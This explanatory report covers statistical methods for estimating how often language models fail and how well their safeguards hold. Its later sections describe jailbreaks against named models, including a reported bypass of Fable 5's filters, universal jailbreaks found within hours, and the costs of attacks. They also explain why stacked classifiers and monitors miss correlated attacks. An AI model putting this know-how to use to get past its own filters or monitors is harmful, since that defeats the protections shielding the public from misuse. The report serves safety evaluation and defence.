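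Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so the remaining ones are harder to find, and removing them improves reliability less. In their data from a command and control system, the estimated time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 units between the 40th and the 130th failure. Total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364 units, so making the program 3.7 times as reliable took nearly 12 times as much testing.

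They also point out that software usually fails because of an unusual combination of events, not because of too much measurable stress, such as the load on a beam. An engineer therefore can't test software at one stress level and calculate how it will behave at another.

Neither argument sets a limit that applies to every system. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input a month could meet the same standard after 16 days of fast testing. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini deny that they had set a numerical limit. They add that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, but that the main doubt is then whether the test setup and the method of judging answers can be trusted. The same doubt applies to language model developers, who can run millions of automated tests.

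To get a better estimate from the same number of tests, a tester needs more information than the count of passes and failures. One recent method uses related tasks and prior knowledge, another uses patterns in the failures, and a third uses each request's chance of producing a harmful answer.

### Pooling evidence across tasks

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes HIP-LLM, a method that pools evidence from related tasks. The method divides use into domains, such as coding, and each domain into subdomains, such as basic Python and data science. Results in one subdomain affect the estimates for others in the same domain, but not in other domains.

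Let θ be the success probability in a subdomain, and suppose the model succeeds on C of N test tasks. HIP-LLM assumes

C ~ Binomial(N, θ)

θ ~ Beta(μν, (1 − μ)ν),

where μ is the expected success rate in the domain and ν measures how similar its subdomains are. For given values of μ and ν, the average estimate of θ is

(C + μν)/(N + ν).

This has the same effect as adding ν imaginary tests with a success rate of μ. With μ = 0.9 and ν = 50, a subdomain with 7 successes in 10 tests gets an estimate of 87%, close to the domain's rate. With 700 successes in 1,000 tests, the estimate is 71%, close to the subdomain's own rate of 70%.

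The values of μ and ν are unknown, so the method estimates them from the test results in the whole domain and the assessor's prior beliefs. The assessor gives a range of plausible beliefs instead of one, which is why the method's name includes "imprecise probability". The program repeats the calculation for many points in that range and reports the lowest and highest results.

Finally, the method weights each subdomain by its share of the operational profile. If p is the resulting overall success probability, the chance of completing n independent tasks without a failure is pⁿ.

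Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested four models on two coding and two reading tests. GPT-4o's accuracy was 90.9% on one reading test, BoolQ, and 55.2% on the other, RACE-H. A model's overall accuracy is an average of its accuracy on each kind of task, weighted by how often that task occurs in use, so it changes with the mix of tasks.

| Share of RACE-H tasks | GPT-4o: one task | GPT-4o: ten in a row | Claude Sonnet 4.5: one task | Claude Sonnet 4.5: ten in a row |
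|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 26% | 89% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% | 85% | 19% |

The two models are nearly equal for the first user and far apart for the second. But the 55.2% figure may be a mistake, because the paper's text ranks GPT-4o second of the four models on RACE-H, while its accuracy table ranks GPT-4o last by a wide margin.

The experiments don't show that HIP-LLM is more accurate than simpler methods. In a simulation with 1,900 tests and a true success rate of 58.6%, its central estimates ranged from 57.1% to 57.5% when the weights were based on dataset sizes instead of the true profile. A basic model without pooling or informative prior beliefs gave 57.3%. All these estimates were too low, partly because the weights were wrong.

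These systems also failed on a large share of tasks, whereas serious safety failures should be rare, and prior beliefs matter much more when failures are rare. Take a simplified version with one kind of task. One assessor expects 1 failure in 10,000 and gives this belief the weight of 1,000 tests. Another expects 1 in 1,000 and gives that the weight of 10,000 tests. Both then see 10,000 tests without a failure. Their estimates are

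0.1/(1,000 + 10,000) ≈ 1 in 110,000

10/(10,000 + 10,000) = 1 in 2,000.

After the same run with no failures, they still differ by a factor of 55. HIP-LLM would report this range, which is better than hiding it behind one number, but only more evidence can narrow it.

### Sampling where failures are likely

Ordinary sampling takes many tests to estimate a rare failure rate precisely, because its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the failure rate and n is the number of tests. A system with "five-nines" reliability succeeds 99.999% of the time, so it fails once in 100,000 tests on average. Measuring that rate to within a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million tests. If failures follow a pattern, a tester can reduce this number by testing more heavily where failures are common and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling.

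Kim and colleagues looked for patterns in models' failures on school mathematics problems. They wrote nine templates in which names and numbers could vary, with about 100,000 versions of each. On a problem about coloured juggling balls, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, came from versions with the fraction 2/7. On a problem about sugar and water, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures came from versions in which the ratio had 1 for the cups of water. The model often needlessly converted cups to teaspoons.

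Their program finds such patterns with the cross-entropy method:

1. It draws problems at random, with every value equally likely, and checks the model's answers.
2. It finds the values that occur most in the failures and makes them somewhat more likely in the next draw.
3. It repeats this for ten rounds.
4. It mixes in some of the original random sampling, so that every problem can still occur.
5. It estimates the failure probability from the new sample, giving each failure on a problem z a weight of P(z)/Q(z).

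Here P(z) is the problem's original probability and Q(z) is its probability under the new sampling. The estimate is

(1/N) × Σ f(z) × P(z)/Q(z),

where N is the number of tests and f(z) is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The weights cancel the effect of drawing difficult problems more often.

Suppose 1% of requests contain a certain phrase, and the system fails on 9% of those requests but on only 1 in 100,000 of the rest. The overall failure probability is about 0.091%. Ordinary sampling of 10,000 requests would find about 9 failures, with a standard error of about a third of the estimate. If half the sample contains the phrase instead, the tester finds about 450 failures among those requests. Each is weighted by the phrase's share of real requests divided by its share of the sample, or 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The standard error falls to about 7% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need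 about 25 times as many tests to reach the same precision.

The largest saving that Kim and colleagues measured was much greater, at 156 times fewer tests for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, but it was an exception. The 17 savings they published with the same setting for the mixed-in random sampling and the most votes per problem range from none to 156 times, with a median of about 4.6.

The method counted a failure only when the majority of several answers, or "votes", was wrong. Voting removes random mistakes and leaves systematic ones, which are easier to target. For the combination with the 156-fold saving, using 4 votes instead of 16 reduced the saving to almost nothing. Users of a deployed system normally get one answer, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well in that case.

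The estimates distinguished models that would look equally good on an ordinary benchmark. On one template with 16 votes, the failure rates were 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The lowest positive rate in the study was 0.017%, which is 17 times the five-nines failure rate of 0.001%. The results reached five nines only where a model had no failures, which gave an upper bound of 0.00053%. That bound comes from a million draws that weren't all independent, because they reused stored answers to about 100,000 problems.

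Applying the method to safety would be harder. A mathematics template lists every possible problem and its probability, and a program can check the answers. Nobody has such a list for the ways people ask for dangerous help. A tester could write templates for harmful requests, varying the subject, the language and the user's stated reason, but the estimate would apply only to requests the templates can produce. Developers can still train the model on the failures the search finds, or add a filter for them.

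### Extrapolating from the worst requests

Recording only whether one answer was harmful discards information. A request that gets a harmful answer once in 100 attempts is more worrying than one that gets it once in a billion, yet both would probably pass a single test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls the chance that a request gets a harmful answer its elicitation probability, which is F(x) in the formula above. A tester can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same request. The tester can also calculate the probability of one particular harmful answer directly from the probabilities the model gives each token.

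The method uses the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to predict the highest in a large deployment. It converts each elicitation probability p into a score,

score = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. For many kinds of distribution, extreme value theory predicts that the highest scores follow a straight line against the logarithm of their rarity:

ln(1/n) = a × score + b,

where a share 1/n of requests has at least that score. The program fits a and b to the ten highest scores and extends the line to larger n.

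Suppose a test of 1,000 requests finds that the top 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the top 1 in 1,000 have at least one in 10,000. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the trend follows a straight line, each further tenfold increase in n reduces −ln p by another third.

| Rarity of the request | −ln p | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
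| 1 in 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% | Forecast |

None of the 1,000 test requests would be likely to produce a harmful answer if sent once. But a deployment with a million requests would probably include one request that produces a harmful answer about 6.5% of the times it is sent.

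Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities: the highest elicitation probability among n requests, the share of requests above a chosen threshold, and the chance of at least one harmful answer if the model answers each request once. The last is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

The probability of at least one safety failure across many requests can be high even if the probability for each request is low. With 100,000 independent requests that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, it is about 63%.

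The method was tested on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a model wrote 100,000 requests. The method used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

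The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. The largest errors were mostly about tiny probabilities, and the average absolute error was under 2 percentage points.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which is easy to calculate but misses other wordings. In a smaller and more realistic test, the team sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests and searched them for a key term. In three quarters of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

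The longest forecasts covered a deployment about 1,000 times as large as the test. Forecasting from 1,000 requests to 100 million would mean extrapolating by a factor of 100,000. Jones and colleagues argue that this is only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale, but they have no data on whether the line stays straight that far.

Kim and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt that it always does. If a system fails because of one feature, such as the fraction 2/7, and that feature occurs in 1 in 100,000 requests, a test of 1,000 requests has only a 1% chance of including it. The ten highest scores would usually come from other requests and show no sign of the problem.

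### Requests within a conversation

The rule of three and the standard formulas behind the other methods assume that tests are independent. Requests in the same conversation aren't, because the model's earlier answers are part of the input for its next one. If the model accepts a user's false claim to be a doctor, for example, it may give several harmful answers in a row.

Suppose the 10,000 clean tests were 1,000 conversations of ten requests each. The tester can safely say at most 3 in 1,000 conversations contain a failure. If each failing conversation had only one harmful answer, the limit would be 3 in 10,000 requests, as before. If all ten answers were harmful, the limit would be 3 in 1,000 requests, or 300,000 failures over 100 million requests. Because the tests found no failures, they can't show which case is closer to the truth.

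HIP-LLM avoids the problem by treating a whole task as one test and starting each task in a new session. This is reasonable for separate questions, but Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues exclude long-running agents and systems that remember earlier sessions. Testing those requires sampling complete conversations or jobs of realistic length, because single questions, however many are asked, can't reveal a failure that only appears after two hours of work.

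### One number for different users

Zhao, who also worked on HIP-LLM, argues that a language model's reliability depends on who is using it and under what conditions. Users disagree about what counts as a failure, send different requests, and word the same request differently. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing the format of the prompt, but not its meaning, altered LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

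An average can mislead badly, as the cybersecurity example shows. If 10,000 test requests drawn from the public's profile produce no failures, the upper bound on the public's failure rate is 0.03%. But only about 50 of those requests would be on cybersecurity, and the upper bound for those alone is about 6%, so the security firm would learn almost nothing from the test.

Zhao proposes that each claim should specify the users, the unit of use, the failures that count, the version of the system and the level of confidence required. In a hypothetical example, a company will accept a billing assistant only if the 95% upper bound on serious failures is below 2.5% of conversations. The test gives an estimate of 1.8% with an upper bound of 2.9%, so the company should not accept the assistant yet. If the conversations are independent and the bound was calculated with the textbook formula, those figures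 imply a test of about 400 conversations. About 1,000 would lower the bound to 2.5% if the estimate stayed the same.

This is a sound argument against using one number for every purpose, but a developer still needs an average over all users, weighted by usage, to estimate how many harmful answers its system will give in total. Separate figures also take more testing. Bounding the failure rate at 3 in 10,000 for each of 20 groups of users would take 200,000 tests without a failure. Pooling could reduce that number if the groups are similar, but similarity is hard to check when failures are rare. Zhao presents the proposal as a research agenda, and nobody has yet tested it as a whole. Zhao also says that a change to the weights, prompts or filters can invalidate a claim, which leaves open how much old evidence a developer can reuse.

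### Attackers

All these estimates assume that requests are drawn from a fixed distribution, but an attacker chooses requests in response to the system's answers. The simplest strategy is to keep trying. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, an attacker needs about 3/p attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, by the same calculation as the rule of three. At a failure probability of 3 in 10,000, that is about 10,000 attempts, which an automated attack could make in an afternoon. Jones and colleagues found that repetition can extract harmful information even when no single request does so reliably.

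Attackers can also share jailbreaks that work. Suppose one jailbreak always succeeds but makes up only 1 in 10 million requests, so it adds 0.1 failures per million. If someone posts it online and its share rises to 1 in 10,000, it adds 100 per million. The failure probability has risen sharply although the system hasn't changed, and no test that sampled from last month's requests could have predicted the increase.

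Jones and colleagues limit their misuse forecasts to attackers who don't adapt. Zhao argues that security needs its own evidence, drawn from adversarial testing and worst-case analysis. The number of attempts and hours that skilled attackers need to break the system is more informative about its security than its failure probability in ordinary use.

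## Safety margins in engineering and in safety classifiers

When Anthropic sets a filter to block some requests that are probably harmless, it calls the extra strictness a safety margin. Engineers use the same term for the gap between the load on a structure and the load at which it breaks, and they have standard ways to calculate how much protection that gap gives.

### Load and capacity

Load is the demand on a structure, such as the weight on a beam, and capacity is the largest load the structure can bear. The structure fails when load exceeds capacity. The factor of safety is the average capacity divided by the average load, so a beam with an average capacity of 10 tonnes and an average load of 6 tonnes has a factor of safety of 1.67.

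This ratio ignores variation. Some beams are weaker than average, and some loads are heavier. The reliability index, β, takes both into account:

β = (mean capacity − mean load) / √(variance of capacity + variance of load).

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how far values typically lie from their average. If the standard deviations are 1.5 tonnes for capacity and 1 tonne for load,

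β = (10 − 6) / √(1.5² + 1²) = 4/1.80 ≈ 2.2.

If load and capacity are independent and normally distributed (each follows a bell curve), the failure probability is the share of a normal distribution more than β standard deviations below its mean. For a β of 2.2, that is about 1.3%.

| Beam | Mean capacity and load | Standard deviations | Factor of safety | β | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
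| Original | 10 and 6 | 1.5 and 1 | 1.67 | 2.2 | 1.3% |
| Twice the variation | 10 and 6 | 3 and 2 | 1.67 | 1.1 | 13% |
| Weaker but more uniform | 8 and 6 | 0.5 and 0.4 | 1.33 | 3.1 | 0.09% |

Doubling both standard deviations makes failure ten times as likely without changing the factor of safety. The third beam has the lowest factor of safety but is by far the safest. Very small failure probabilities are less trustworthy than these because they depend on extreme loads and unusually weak beams, which engineers rarely observe.

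### The margin in Anthropic's filters

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) sorts cybersecurity requests into benign, ambiguous and harmful. An ambiguous request clearly concerns security but could serve defence, such as a request to look for vulnerabilities in software. A request to build a chain of exploits (programs that take advantage of vulnerabilities) is harmful. The filters are meant to block both ambiguous and harmful requests. As a safety margin, they also block requests that are probably benign but have a small chance of being harmful. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch and has adjusted it since.

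The band catches some harmful requests that look more innocent than they are and limits the damage from some jailbreaks. Suppose an unusual wording makes every request look slightly safer to the filter. Requests just above the blocking threshold now get through, and most of those are harmless. A request for an exploit chain still scores far above the threshold, so the filter blocks it. Anthropic calls this kind of wording a minor jailbreak, as distinct from a narrow harmful jailbreak, which gets one specific kind of dangerous help, and a universal jailbreak, which gets a whole class of it.

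Amazon researchers found a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards soon after its launch. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended access to both. Anthropic considers the jailbreak minor. Its main evidence is that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration.

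That evidence is about how much the attacker gained, and it doesn't show how far the requests were from the ones the filters most need to block. Anthropic's categories leave this unclear. In the June post, finding vulnerabilities is an example of an ambiguous request, which lies outside the margin. In a follow-up post, Anthropic's four categories are prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use, where "dual use" means work that can help both attackers and defenders. Anthropic now classifies finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find as low-risk dual use, which largely overlaps with the margin, but developing exploits as high-risk dual use.

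So whether the Amazon researchers got past the margin depends partly on which list one uses. It also depends on other companies' models. As those models improve, more kinds of vulnerability count as ones that "other models can also find", and requests to find them move into the low-risk category even if Fable and its filters stay the same.

### The missing numbers

To calculate a failure probability, an engineer needs a scale on which to measure distance and an estimate of how much load and capacity vary. Neither of Anthropic's posts gives a scale, a measure of variation or an overall failure probability for the filters. A developer could calculate them from its filter's scores, though. Suppose harmful requests score 4 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and the filter blocks everything that scores 1 or more. The threshold doesn't vary, so

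β = (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5,

and if the scores follow a normal distribution, 6.7% of harmful requests get through. Lowering the threshold to 0 widens the margin. It raises β to 2 and reduces the share that gets through to 2.3%, at the price of more false alarms.

Now suppose attackers find a wording that lowers the score of every harmful request by 3. With the threshold at 1, half of the harmful requests get through. With the threshold at 0, 31% do. The wider margin still helps, but a developer who had measured only ordinary harmful requests would have expected just 2.3% to get through. Unlike the weight on a bridge, attacks depend on where the classifier is weak, because attackers keep trying until they find a weakness.

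Anthropic reports that after it trained a new classifier, the filters blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. This figure is useful, but it provides little evidence of how well the filters would block techniques that nobody has reported yet.

The follow-up post also proposes a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, from 0 to 4, on which each level is several times as serious as the one below. The rating depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The scale measures the consequences of a failure, not how close a system is to one. A jailbreak's rating can also change as existing tools improve. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December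 2021. The jailbreak would have received a higher rating then, but it would receive a 0 today because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

### Expert effort as a measure of capacity

Another measure of capacity is the number of hours skilled people need to defeat a system's safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The institute's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model and more than 7 hours in the other, about 40 times as long. They expect a novice would need far longer. They have found universal jailbreaks in every system they have tested.

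A single model's safeguards can be much harder to defeat for some harmful requests than for others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's testing, Davies describes a model that took about 5 hours to defeat for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took between 30 minutes and 5 hours. Davies attributes the improvement mainly to companies' investment in safeguards, not to smarter models. In data from a public competition, the institute found that models' scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attacks.

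Unlike the width of Anthropic's band, hours are a scale that anyone can read, so it is possible to put them into the formula for β. Let load be the time an attacker is willing to spend and capacity the time that an attack takes. Such times tend to differ by factors, so it makes sense to use their logarithms. Suppose the typical attacker gives up after 1 hour, the safeguards typically take 7 hours to defeat, and one standard deviation is a factor of 4 for both. Then

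β = ln(7/1) / √((ln 4)² + (ln 4)²) = 1.95/1.96 ≈ 1.0,

and about 16% of attackers succeed. If the safeguards typically take 10 minutes to defeat, about 82% succeed. With a standard deviation of a factor of 2, the figures are 2.4% and 97%. Going from 10 minutes to 7 hours is a large improvement in both cases, but the share of attackers who still succeed differs nearly sevenfold, and one time per model can't tell us which figure is closer.

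Davies calls the time needed "a pretty rough metric". It is rough partly because it depends on who attacks and what they know. Before the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI let the UK institute see the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of its safety monitor and the labels its classifiers gave, none of which real attackers have. In every round of testing, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expects more testing to find similar ones.

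FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures an attacker's effort in dollars. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it automatically combined known jailbreak techniques and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a given field.

| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 ($24 for cybersecurity alone) |
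| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; over $14,000 |

The UK institute's experts defeated GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards within hours, while FAR.AI's tools found no universal jailbreak. These results are compatible because the institute had inside information and could adapt its attacks, FAR.AI simulated an attacker who makes little effort, and OpenAI had fixed some weaknesses between the two tests. But a tester who wants to calculate β has to decide how much attacker effort to assume. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* notes that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models.

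OpenAI's own search for universal jailbreaks used more than 700,000 GPU hours. The best one it found let an attacker complete 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark, and none after OpenAI added further protections. Reporting only the last result would make the system look far stronger than the UK institute found it to be.

The effort required to jailbreak a system can also fall while the system stays the same. The 10-minute result came from a weakness that was already public, so the experts only had to find and apply it. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even for the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool can replace some of the expert hours with computing power.

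Even a good measure of effort doesn't show how much harm a successful attack does. The institute warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, since the answer could be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. Developers also don't always publish a measure of effort. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but doesn't give the hours or money needed to jailbreak either model.

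### Layers that fail together

Developers combine several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses, an approach called defence in depth. If a model's training fails to stop 10% of harmful requests and a filter also misses 10%, it is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that 1% get past both. The correct formula is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails | first fails).

This equals the simple product only if the filter is as good at catching the requests that the model failed to refuse as it is at catching the others. Suppose that 5% of harmful requests have a form that neither layer recognises, and that each layer independently misses 5.3% of the rest. Each layer still misses 10% in total, but together they miss

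5% + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 5.3%,

which is more than five times the simple product.

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 suggest that such overlap is common. Its monitoring system checks both the user's prompt and the model's answer, and the GPT-5.6 system card gives the share of high-risk test cases that the system caught. The table converts these figures into miss rates and also shows the product of the two.

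| Field | Missed in the prompt | Missed in the answer | Product | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 12.3% | 10.3% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 25.1% | 20.2% | 5.1% | 19.4% |

OpenAI doesn't define "overall". If it means that neither check caught the case, the system missed about four times as many cases as it would if the checks failed independently. In cybersecurity, checking both the prompt and the answer caught less than one percentage point more cases than checking the answer alone. This isn't very surprising because the same kind of monitor does both checks, and a prompt that disguises its purpose will often lead to an answer that does too. The test cases were deliberately difficult, so these miss rates are probably higher than those for typical harmful requests.

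For biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". This is a sensible aim, but checking it requires testing the classifiers on the harmful requests that the model failed to refuse, not just testing each layer separately. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Multiplying the remaining 8.5% and 41% by the monitors' 19.4% miss rate would suggest that 1.6% of such attacks get past both layers with Astra and 8% with Sol. But the monitors' figure comes from other test cases and the older system, and the jailbreaks that still work on Astra may be unusually hard for a monitor to catch.

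The same mistake is possible with the steps of a long attack. OpenAI is less concerned about jailbreaks that work for only one task, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model and the attacker would need a new jailbreak each time. If each of 50 steps had an independent 20% chance of being blocked, only about one attempt in 70,000 would get through every step (0.8⁵⁰). With a universal jailbreak the steps are not independent, because whatever got the first one through will probably work for the rest.

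### From attacker effort to expected harm

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a hypothetical developer could argue that its assistant adds less than a certain amount of expected harm. Like the calculation with hours above, their method compares how long an attack takes with how long attackers are willing to spend. It has the advantage of measuring the first of these separately for each of several testers:

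1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the steps towards a particular harm.
2. A red team, whose members are paid to defeat the safeguards, tries to get useful answers to these requests. The developer records how many requests each member gets answered and how long it takes.
3. The developer adds the time an attacker would lose to account bans. A second red team estimates this separately, so that bans don't interrupt the main test.
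4. The developer combines the results into an estimate of E(r), the time needed to get around the safeguards for r requests.

The expected harm per year is

a × D × ∫ p(t) × f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to work, and p(t) is the chance of success after working for a time t. The integral is the average chance of success over all attackers. The added harm, or uplift, is the expected harm with the assistant minus the expected harm without it.

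Safeguards reduce p(t) by slowing attackers down. If an attacker makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them. The model assumes that the attacker's chance of success is the same at the end of either period.

Suppose getting around the safeguards takes as long as the rest of the work, so the total time doubles. An attacker who works for 60 days with safeguards then has the same chance of success as one who works for 30 days without them. In this example, 15 days of work without safeguards is too little to succeed.

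| Attacker gives up after | Share of attackers | Success: no assistant | Success: no safeguards | Success: safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 60 days | 30% | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| 120 days | 20% | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| Weighted average | | 0.55% | 3.7% | 1.1% |

With 10 attempts a year and damage of $1 billion per success, the expected harm is $55 million a year without the assistant, $370 million with the assistant but no safeguards, and $110 million with both. The safeguards reduce the added harm from $315 million to $55 million a year. If the developer has set a limit of $100 million a year on added harm, it can release the assistant with safeguards but not without them.

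The red team keeps testing after release, and the developer commits to improving the safeguards or restricting access within a month if the estimated risk is heading for the limit. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak suddenly appearing. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to reach the limit because attackers still needed time to do the work, so responding within a month would have been fast enough.

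#### Objections

Clymer and colleagues say that some of the model's assumptions are false. It assumes a fixed number of attempts, but a capable assistant might encourage more people to try. It also assumes that attempts are independent, but a single jailbreak posted online could help many attackers. They say a developer can compensate by choosing pessimistic values, but warn that too much pessimism would "cry wolf" and burden companies for no reason.

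A more serious weakness is that several of the most important numbers come from expert judgement. The result is proportional to both the number of attempts and the damage from each success. If the example had 100 attempts a year instead of 10, the added harm with safeguards would be $550 million, far above the limit. Red-teaming would not reveal the mistake, because it measures only how long the safeguards take to defeat.

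The argument also covers only some attackers and harms. The attackers are novices with less than $30,000 who need at least two weeks of work. If someone could cause great harm with a few requests, a developer that takes a month to respond would be too late. Clymer and colleagues leave that problem open. They also acknowledge that the red team's requests are hard to choose when many routes lead to the same harm.

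Finally, attackers can use other companies' assistants. FAR.AI argues that safety across the industry depends on the weakest models within reach. Suppose a rival already offers an equally capable assistant with no effective safeguards. Attackers' average chance of success is then 3.7% whatever the developer does, so releasing its own assistant adds almost no harm, even without safeguards. Every company could use the others' weak safeguards to excuse its own. A developer can guard against this by also keeping the added harm below the limit when it is calculated as if no rival assistant were available.

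## Comparing releases when the weights change

New weights can change the answer to any request, so test results for one release may not apply to the next. Testers usually run the same tests on both releases and compare the number of failures. They can learn much more from the same answers if they also record which prompts' results changed.

### Paired comparison

Suppose a tester sends the same 1,000 harmful prompts to two releases. The old one gives 40 harmful answers and the new one gives 58.

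| | New release: safe answer | New release: harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Old release: safe answer | 930 | 30 |
| Old release: harmful answer | 12 | 28 |

A tester who sees only the totals has to treat them as two separate samples. The average failure rate is 4.9%, so the difference in standard errors is

z = (0.058 − 0.040) / √(2 × 0.049 × 0.951/1,000) ≈ 1.86.

If the releases were equally safe, a difference at least this large would occur about 6% of the time. This p-value of about 0.06 is just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

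A paired comparison uses only the 42 prompts on which the releases differ. If they were equally safe, each of these prompts would be as likely to be newly fixed as newly failed, like the toss of a coin. But 30 are newly failed and only 12 newly fixed. McNemar's test, the standard test for such data, gives

z = (30 − 12) / √(30 + 12) ≈ 2.78,

with a p-value of just under 0.006. (An exact calculation with coin-toss probabilities gives 0.008.) The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from 0.5 to 3.1 percentage points, compared with −0.1 to 3.7 for separate samples. The paired interval is narrower because some prompts are hard for both releases, and this shared difficulty no longer adds to the uncertainty.

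A model may answer the same prompt safely once and harmfully the next time, so some results would change even if the weights didn't. These random changes go in both directions about equally often, so they don't bias the test. Running the old release twice shows how many to expect. Groups of similar prompts are a bigger problem. If 15 of the 30 newly failed prompts are rewordings of one request, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to 15.

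### Testing that a release is not much worse

A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that a new release is as safe as the old one, because the test may have been too small to detect a difference. Suppose that on 200 prompts, the new release fails 4 that the old one passed and passes 3 that the old one failed. The difference is far from significant, but the 95% interval for the change in failure rate runs from −2.1 to 3.1 points, so the new release could still be 2 points worse.

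A non-inferiority test checks whether the release is worse by more than a stated amount, called the margin. The tester chooses the margin before seeing the results, and the release passes only if the whole confidence interval for the drop in score lies below it. With a margin of 1 point, the release in the 200-prompt example fails because a small test gives a wide interval. Using few prompts therefore counts against the developer, whereas in an ordinary significance test it helps a developer who wants to report "no significant regression".

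The number of prompts needed depends on how many get a different result from the new release. If 4.2% of results change, as in the first example, but equally in both directions, a tester needs about 3,300 prompts to give the new release an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 1 percentage point. If each release is tested on a separate sample and the failure rate is 4%, the tester needs about 6,000 prompts for each release.

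Choosing the margin means judging how much harm a decline would do. A developer might accept a one-point rise in mildly rude answers but not a one-point rise in help with weapons. Small losses can also add up. If each release may be up to 1 point worse than the one before, five releases in a row could pass while the system becomes nearly 5 points worse. The same problem occurs in drug trials, where statisticians call it biocreep. A developer can avoid it by also comparing each release with a fixed older one.

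### Many categories at once

Developers usually test many kinds of harm. Anthropic's standard set of harmful requests covers 16 policy areas in seven languages, or 112 combinations. If a new release were exactly as safe as the old one, tests at the 0.05 level would still flag five or six combinations on average, about half of them as regressions. Testing only the 16 areas would give a 56% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁶) of at least one false alarm, if the areas were independent.

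The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 16 areas, the threshold becomes 0.05/16, or about 0.003. If the rise from 40 to 58 failures were the worst of 16 results, it would no longer count as clear.

Too strict a correction can hide a real regression in one area. When new prompts are easy to get, it is better to use the first round to find suspicious areas and then test those again on new prompts. A false alarm will usually disappear in the second round.

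### Nine model families under pressure

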